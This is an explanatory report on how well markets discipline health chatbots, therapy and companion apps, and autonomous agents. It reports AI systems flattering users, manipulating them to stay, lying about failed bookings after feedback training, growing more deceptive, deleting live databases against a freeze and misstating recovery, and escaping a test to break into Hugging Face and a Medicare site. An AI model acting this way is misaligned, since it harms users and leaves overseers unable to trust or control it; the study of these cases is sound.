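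ChatGPT Health handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but in more than half of its answers on emergency cases, it rated the case as less urgent than physicians had. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. Warnings pointing people to a suicide crisis line appeared less reliably when someone described a specific plan than in lower-risk cases.

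dpa-AFX's *Independent Review Raises Safety Concerns Over ChatGPT Health Feature* reports that the researchers also found ChatGPT Health much more likely to play down symptoms if the patient mentioned a friend who thought it was nothing serious. A worried person may like hearing that her friend is right, and she may have just as little reason to complain about unnecessary caution. ChatGPT Health recommended medical attention that the physicians thought unnecessary in nearly 65% of answers on non-urgent cases, including a three-day sore throat. Someone who sees a doctor about a sore throat and learns that it is harmless will probably feel relieved, and her insurer or health service may pay for the visit.

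OpenAI welcomed independent research but replied that the test might not reflect real use. According to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, a spokesperson said that people were meant to ask follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access while the company worked on safety and reliability. Mount Sinai's statement that 40 million people a day were using the tool therefore seems mistaken. Other reports give that figure for everyone who asks ChatGPT about health.

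Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, give OpenAI's objection some support. They point out that the 51.6% error rate for emergencies comes from 64 answers, 33 of them wrong, to four cases covering two conditions. Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. ChatGPT Health was therefore wrong in 5 of 32 answers, or about 16%, on the other condition, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

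In the original test, the chatbot also had to choose one of four letters and was not allowed to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the four emergencies to six recent models and varied the format.

| Format | Emergencies rated less urgent |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer with a letter | 17% |
| Patient's wording, answer in prose | 50% |
| Patient's wording, answer with a letter | 21% |

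The models did worst in prose, the format closest to ordinary use. But every supposed error in prose fell into the second most urgent category (see a doctor within 48 hours). The typical advice was to be seen that day and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. A physician rated 20 of 23 of the models' answers safe, in a sample that deliberately included difficult ones. 37% of the prose answers included at least one question for the patient, which went unanswered because the test allowed only a single message.

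Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region, so their results don't rule out problems with it. Every model they tested had trouble with one of the asthma cases in every format, but the reviewing physician did not think that this patient necessarily needed an emergency department. If doctors disagree about the right answer, a patient reading a model's answer at home has little chance of judging it herself.

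Users also can't rely on how confident a chatbot seems. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested the chatbots on 112 written cases and asked how confident they were. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of the answers that included a confidence rating, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency.

The Mount Sinai study reached OpenAI within weeks of the launch, years before users could have found the pattern from their own experience. OpenAI still widened access in July by rolling out a dedicated health space in ChatGPT, when hundreds of millions of people a week were already asking ChatGPT for health advice, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). Mount Sinai planned to test later versions, which would show whether the asthma advice had improved.

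### Therapy chatbots

Depression and anxiety often ease with time, and people tend to seek help when they feel worst, so a therapy chatbot can look effective even if it doesn't help. A trial with a comparison group can separate the chatbot's effect from recovery that would have happened anyway.

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College trained on conversations based on established therapy methods. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot or a waiting list, as the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* describes. Depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users, anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas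 Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

Those percentages include improvement that would have happened without Therabot. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points on a 27-point scale among users and by 4.2 points among people on the waiting list. A depressed user could therefore have expected a little over half of her improvement without the chatbot. The other 3.7 points are still a substantial benefit, but she couldn't have told how much of her improvement came from Therabot.

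A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are getting nothing. Limbic, a company that makes AI tools for mental health care, compared its generative app with a digital workbook in a trial of 540 American adults. People used the app much more than the workbook, but symptoms in the two groups improved by similar amounts. The trial dates from 2024, so it is only weak evidence about newer products, but it shows that a company could double the use of its therapy app without improving users' symptoms any further.

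Therabot's results don't carry over to chatbots in general. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes Therabot's developers as saying that existing companion bots can be highly engaging but "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". The developers also warned that generative chatbots can endanger people in a crisis if no clinician is supervising.

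Moore, Grabb and colleagues at Stanford and other universities reported similar dangers in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025). Models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression, and newer, larger models were no better than older ones. The researchers also sent chatbots messages suggesting delusions, suicidal thoughts or other symptoms. Human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, and commercial therapy bots about half the time. In reply to a message from someone claiming to be dead, one bot sympathised with their feelings about having passed away.

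A user is unlikely to complain about a chatbot that agrees with him. A person with depression might notice a cold or insulting reply and leave, so customers could put some pressure on a company over stigmatizing replies. They can do much less about a chatbot that is warm but gives wrong advice. Emotional dependence on chatbots and the lawsuits over suicides raise the same problem more acutely in the market for companion apps.

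### What proving quality cost Woebot

Woebot, one of the first therapy chatbots, mainly used replies its staff had written in advance. About 1.5 million people had used it before the company shut it down on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company also wanted to use newer language models, and Darcy said the FDA had not yet worked out how to handle them.

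A company that seeks approval for its product as a treatment has to pay for trials and wait for a decision. Its rivals can start selling at once by offering a general chatbot or calling their product a wellness app. If customers can't tell which product is better, they won't pay enough extra to cover the cost of proving quality, much as in Zhang and colleagues' quality trap.

The closure is only weak evidence, though. Darcy had a reason to blame the regulator, and Woebot's scripted replies may have become unattractive once people could talk to ChatGPT. If so, people rejected Woebot because it was outdated, and perhaps less engaging, without knowing which product helped people more.

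### Who can judge for the buyer?

Developers pay doctors to assess their models. In May 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which 262 physicians wrote marking criteria that add or subtract points. For example, an answer might earn 8 points for recommending emergency care and 4 for asking about breathing, but lose 6 for giving a wrong dose. If 20 points were available, it would score (8 + 4 − 6) / 20, or 30%. Another AI model marks the answers, and OpenAI found that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

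HealthBench gives developers a public score to compete on. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 32% and that o3, released less than a year later, scored 60%. But a model with a good average can still give dangerous answers. When OpenAI generated 16 answers to each conversation and counted only the worst, o3's score fell by about a third.

OpenAI also wrote HealthBench, the test it uses to advertise its models, although it published the questions and criteria for others to check. A more serious limitation is that HealthBench marks the model's next reply in a fixed conversation, so it can't show whether a real person would have mentioned the important symptom or acted on the reply. Bean and colleagues compared their participants' results with the models' scores on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of the people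 using it got the right answer. Patients simulated by another AI model predicted people's choices only weakly. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend testing with real users before any health product goes on sale.

Medical regulators can demand such tests. The FDA treats software intended to diagnose or treat a disease as a medical device, and companies that market a new kind of device usually have to provide evidence that it is safe and works. Whether a product needs that evidence therefore depends largely on what the company claims it is for. OpenAI states that its health features support medical care and are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. By November 2025, when FDA advisers met to discuss generative AI in mental health, the agency had authorised no generative AI device for that use. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports doctors'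 decisions, leaving more products outside its review.

Some American states have restricted AI therapy. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed similar limits that year, while Utah focused on disclosure and privacy. Companies responded. The Associated Press reported that the therapy app Ash stopped serving people in Illinois, and that the app Earkick replaced the description "empathetic AI counselor" with "chatbot for self care."

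These bans don't depend on users recognising bad therapy, but a company may be able to avoid them by changing how it describes its chatbot without changing the chatbot itself. Someone in Illinois can also discuss her depression with a general assistant that isn't sold as a therapist. There is not yet good evidence on whether people in states with these bans now get better help, worse help or none.

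Malpractice law makes doctors pay when their negligence injures a patient. It depends on a professional's duty to that patient, and a chatbot is not a licensed professional. Even when doctors are negligent, few injuries lead to a claim. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospital records from 1984, estimated the share at under 2%. Patients who got their advice from a chatbot at home may be even less likely to connect an injury with that advice.

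A Florida pastor named Winters did connect his medical emergency to ChatGPT's advice. In July 2026 he sued OpenAI, claiming the advice nearly killed him when he had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (CBS News, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and failing to protect people who ask about their health. No court has ruled on those claims yet, and OpenAI tells customers in its terms of use not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Winters wants compensation and a court order halting ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. Winters survived, and an embolism is sudden and severe enough for a patient to ask what went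 wrong.

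## What do users of companion apps reward?

Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening may never have an emergency like Winters's to make her question the habit, even if it is harming her.

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer AI friends, partners and fictional characters to talk to, and many people use ChatGPT in the same way. Market feedback seems well suited to rewarding replies that users like, because users return often, know which product they are using, and can tell within seconds whether they like a reply. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants like ChatGPT. But a reply can please a user without doing her any good. The developer sees how long she stays, how she rates replies and whether she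 renews her subscription, but these don't show whether she is less lonely or has stopped speaking to her sister.

In the reputation formula, a seller that skimps risks losing customers, but a companion app may lose customers by behaving well. Suppose an app with a million users sometimes tells people they are in the wrong, and loses 20,000 more users (2%) than it would if it always took their side. If each user's future business is worth $90, the app's honesty costs it $1.8 million.

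### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

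The researchers then asked 800 people to chat for eight turns with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o about a real quarrel they had been in. About half got a version that approved of what they had done, and the rest got one that disapproved.

| Participants' view after the conversation | Approving model compared with disapproving one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
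| Rating of the replies' quality | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | 13% higher |

In related experiments, participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel, read one AI reply and wrote to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Participants who knew the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a human had written it, but it influenced both groups equally.

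The experiment compared two extremes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, told one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They did not include a neutral model because participants often took neutral replies as approval. A person who dislikes being condemned might still like a model that listened and then pointed out her mistake. Participants also said whether they would return after only one conversation, and their answers may not match what they do. The experiment is good evidence that users prefer approval to condemnation, but weaker evidence that they would leave a tactful, honest adviser for a flatterer.

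### How companions respond to a goodbye

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so they usually gain when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six apps do when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 200 chats per app and said goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers then classified the apps' replies.

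More than half of the replies from PolyBuzz and Talkie were manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The share was 31% at Replika, 27% at Character.ai and 14% at Chai. Across the five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The audit can't show whether the other companies wanted these replies, since a model playing a lover may have learned to be clingy from fiction. But Flourish's result suggests a company can prevent them.

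To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent them.

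| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| The companion has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Plea to stay because the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
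| The companion grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

The cruder tactics would apparently drive customers away. But hinting at one more thing to say kept people chatting longest, and made them no more likely to want to quit than an ordinary goodbye did. A company that tried all five tactics and dropped those that lost it customers would therefore keep the most effective one.

Participants who were given the hint stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment, while some of the other replies provoked anger and a short burst of messages. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. The company's records would still show all of these people as more engaged.

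An extra minute and a half does little harm by itself, and a user who gets the same hint every night may learn to ignore it. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps lose a lot of customers in the long run. Irritation with these tactics could be one reason, but so could boredom.

### Are heavy users worse off?

If people who used companions more were reliably better off, developers could safely aim for more use. In the largest trial in this area, Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

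On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it than lighter users who had started at the same level. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so people whose month was going badly might have talked to ChatGPT more.

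People randomly assigned to the expressive voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, while those assigned to text used it for 4.4. Among people who spent the same amount of time, those with the expressive voice were a little less lonely and less dependent, although this advantage faded with heavy use. A developer that saw only the extra time could not have told whether the voice was helping people or making them dependent.

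Other trials have compared companion users with a control group. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after each daily session in a week-long study, and that they had underestimated how much the chatbot would help. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so AI probably didn't cause some of the improvement. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks, and found that the chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social lives.

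These results don't show that companions are harmful in general. Many users may be right to value them, particularly when they feel lonely. But a trial's average may hide a small number of people whom a companion harms badly, and the usage figures for those people may look excellent.

### Training a model on users' approval

Besides monitoring ratings, developers can train a model to earn better ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using small models and simulated users who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more replies like those rated well and fewer like those rated badly.

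In one test, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the failure, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told an AI therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage them. It gave the rest sensible advice, so someone testing it with typical users would have seen nothing wrong.

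Two remedies helped only partly. When the researchers used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but started to talk users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety training improved scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

All these users were simulated, and the researchers built the situations so that bad conduct would earn good ratings. The experiment therefore shows what training on ratings can do if even a few users reward bad conduct, but not how often real users reward it.

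### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) extended the idea to sellers, politicians and people who post on social media. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

1. A model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two sales pitches. Its instructions were to stay truthful.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played 20 customers with different personalities. Each customer commented on both pitches and chose one.
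3. El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.
4. The trained model wrote pitches for 1,024 new products and competed against its untrained self.
5. Another model, GPT-4o, checked each pitch for claims that misrepresented the product.

For elections, the models wrote campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and for social media they wrote posts based on news articles. The table shows the results for models that also learned from the audience's comments. "Deceptive" means misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other tasks.

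| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases and fell in the sixth. El and Zou's best-known figures make the pattern look stronger than it was, because their summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing that came from a different way of training Llama. Deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% in the version that gained 6.3 percentage points.

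The percentage increases are also large partly because deception was rare to begin with. If each model wrote one pitch per product, Llama's deceptive pitches rose from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much less likely to be chance. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that training a model to win an audience can make it more deceptive even when its instructions forbid deception, and that the size of the effect varies with the model and the task.

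The simulated customers chose once and never received the product. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the description didn't mention silicone. A real buyer who got a hard plastic case could return it and leave a bad review, which might make the seller's next pitch more accurate. The experiment left out returns, reviews, repeat purchases and rivals who might expose a lie, which make up most of market discipline. A single model also played all 20 customers, so they may have shared blind spots that real customers would not.

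El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the untrained one's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training had also made it more persuasive to humans. But these people didn't receive the products either.

The missing feedback matters less when the audience would eventually learn the truth anyway. A buyer finds out what a watch case is made of, but a reader may never find out that a post exaggerated a bombing's death toll. Even after months of use, users of a companion app may still value it as the only one who understands them.

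### What users did about GPT-4o

Training a model on real users' ratings can make it too agreeable. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update trained this way to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users quickly posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and supporting a person who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI said in early May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like the model, and OpenAI released it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at the time.

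Customers had rewarded flattery in their individual ratings, but they punished it with public complaints once it became ridiculous, much as people had punished Google's advice about glue with mockery. The complaints got rid of the excess that people noticed but did not address the ordinary flattery that existed before the bad update. Cheng and colleagues used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates that update, and chose quarrels in which it had sided with someone most readers thought was wrong.

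On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. Many users were furious. Some missed GPT-4o's creative writing or had built their work around it, and others described losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI said paying customers could have GPT-4o back, and the following week it made GPT-5 warmer.

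Customers complained about losing GPT-4o, some cancelled, and OpenAI quickly brought it back. OpenAI considered GPT-4o more sycophantic than its replacement, so the change probably made the average reply more flattering. Some customers wanted the model back for reasons other than flattery, and OpenAI had given people no time to adjust. A company would have had trouble distinguishing these motives by watching its subscriptions.

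In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now had much of what people liked about it. Devoted users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. By then too few customers used GPT-4o for their anger to hurt the company's business much. Relatives of people who had died were also suing OpenAI over the model's behavior, although the company did not give the lawsuits as its reason.

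### What the courts have decided

People who depend on a chatbot are unlikely to complain about it. In the worst cases, the user has died and the complaints come from relatives, who often learn what the chatbot wrote only by reading the conversations afterwards. Those records make it much easier to trace harmful words to a product than it is with social media, but it is still hard to prove that the words caused a death.

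Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. In May 2025 the federal judge in Florida hearing *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let most of her claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the app's output as protected speech. Character Technologies stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so the case ended without a decision on who was responsible for Sewell's death.

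In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death. They claimed that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions for suicide and that OpenAI put profits ahead of children's safety (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used it. No verdict in *Raine v. OpenAI* seems to have been published.

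Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, and others have been filed since. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes one in which a mother blames the chatbot's design. On 16 October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that one concerns a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib, and alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement. The other two allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. All three give only the plaintiffs' side so far.

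These cases have already changed products. Thubron reports that after the Raine lawsuit OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s. A month later it relaxed some of its restrictions on conversations about mental health. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems.

### Rules for companion apps

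In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. The commission can make companies hand over figures that customers never see, such as how long distressed teenagers stay online. It does not seem to have published any findings yet.

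California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion apps to have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its app must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the companion is an AI. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which makes smaller claims more practical. Legislators removed a provision that would have limited unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging use. The law therefore deals mainly with crises and children, and companies may still encourage adults to keep chatting by hinting that the companion has one more thing to say.

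China has gone further. Its draft rules on humanlike AI, published in December 2025, included a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a ban on emotional companions obstructing users who wanted to leave. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. That month, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing such products. Withdrawing them protects users from manipulative companions, but it also takes harmless ones away from people who benefited from them. It is too early to know whether users in China are less lonely or less dependent as a result.

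## What does the market learn when an autonomous agent does damage?

An autonomous agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with little supervision, using files, programs and online accounts much as an employee would. Harm from a companion app may build up over months without the user noticing, but an agent can destroy a company's records in seconds, and the company usually finds out the next time it needs them. Agents have also broken into the computers of organisations that weren't using them, and one of those organisations didn't notice for nearly three months.

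### When customers lose their own data

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, whose tools let people make software by describing it, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using it to build an app. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, according to Fortune (2025), but he restored it himself.

Lemkin complained on X. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and offered him a refund, as SFist (2025) reports. Replit began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones. It also improved its tools for undoing changes and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't touch live code.

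Market discipline rarely works faster than it did here. Lemkin knew what had happened and which product had caused it, and he had an audience. Replit's changes also protected customers who had never heard of him. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes him as saying he "will never trust @Replit again", but the post doesn't show that he or anyone else cancelled.

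A similar accident in April 2026 was harder to blame on one company. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, said a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Rental firms lost bookings, and some had no record of customers arriving to collect cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that PocketOS recovered its data after two days.

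PocketOS was using Cursor's agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the data was stored with the cloud provider Railway. Crane blamed the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making them safe, while others said that user error could not be ruled out (IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026)). A buyer reading about the accident could reasonably avoid any of the four companies or none of them, and a driver waiting at a rental desk would probably have blamed the rental firm.

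Large cloud companies have disputed the cause of such failures too. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an Amazon cloud service had gone down for 13 hours in December 2025 after Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, made changes to it. Amazon called this user error, because an employee had broader access than intended, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It still added safeguards, including a colleague's review before changes to live systems. Both accounts may be accurate, since Kiro made the changes and the employee's access allowed them. But Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to blame user error rather than Kiro.

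Some stories are too poorly documented to learn much from. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work, but the account is unconfirmed.

Companies do withdraw agents that cause trouble, at least in customer service. Sinch, which sells messaging and calling services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 executives in January 2026. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports that 74% of them said they had shut down or rolled back an agent because of failures such as exposing customers' data. Among companies that considered their safeguards fully mature, the figure was 81%. Sinch says this is because companies with better monitoring find more failures, but the companies with mature safeguards may also have deployed more agents.

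Sinch benefits if companies think they need help with agents, so there is reason for some caution about its figures. The research firm Gartner predicts that 40% of companies will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 (IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem*). But 98% of the executives in Sinch's survey were increasing their spending on AI, and a company that shuts down one agent may buy the next from the same developer.

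### When the victim is not a customer

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers. In July 2026 its AI-assisted monitoring detected an intruder in its systems, and the company found that the intruder was an AI agent. The agent had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had tampered with the models and datasets the public uses.

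When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it didn't yet know that the model responsible was OpenAI's. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days* summarises a Reuters report that the agent had escaped from an isolated test, and that OpenAI realised this only after reading Hugging Face's post and searching its own logs. OpenAI said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but wouldn't say what they were.

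In June, another OpenAI agent had broken into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and it obtained both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline from documents released to the Australian parliament. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California).

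| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics website |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| OpenAI found its agent responsible | 18–19 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | About 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It then waited 29 days before emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, read the email the next day and took the site offline on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. He said the company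 had waited to understand the facts first, and that waiting had been a mistake.

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). But a more damaging intrusion could also have gone unnoticed. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it is unknown how many would have found out on their own.

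Victims may also prefer not to publicize an incident. Before the Medicare breach became public, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. He may have wanted time to secure the website, but customers can't react to an incident that neither side discloses.

Both agents that broke in were working inside OpenAI. Neither victim had hired them, so neither had a purchase to cancel, much as a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi has no fare to withhold. If Hugging Face also bought services from OpenAI, it could have stopped buying them, but OpenAI would hardly have noticed the lost revenue.

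Hugging Face did change its choice of AI model during its investigation. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. This should worry anyone relying on market discipline, because safeguards lost some commercial developer a little business, while the attack itself had no such direct effect on OpenAI.

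### Did OpenAI's sales suffer?

OpenAI's revenue gives no sign that other customers punished it once they read the news. In August, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said OpenAI was earning at a rate of more than $40 billion a year and that demand for its agents had risen sharply in recent weeks, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI's annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*. That rise came after OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

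OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to investor documents later seen by the Financial Times. Press reports late that month had given a misleading figure near $70 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that investors had heard revenue was up 70% and applied this to the August figure. A source in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) instead said the higher number included gross revenue from partnerships, to make OpenAI easier to compare with Anthropic. Annualised figures are unreliable in any case, because they typically multiply one month's sales by 12.

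Quarterly revenue figures are a little more reliable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports, again from an unnamed source, that OpenAI took in $10 billion from July to September, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter. Anthropic took in about $17 billion, up around 47%.

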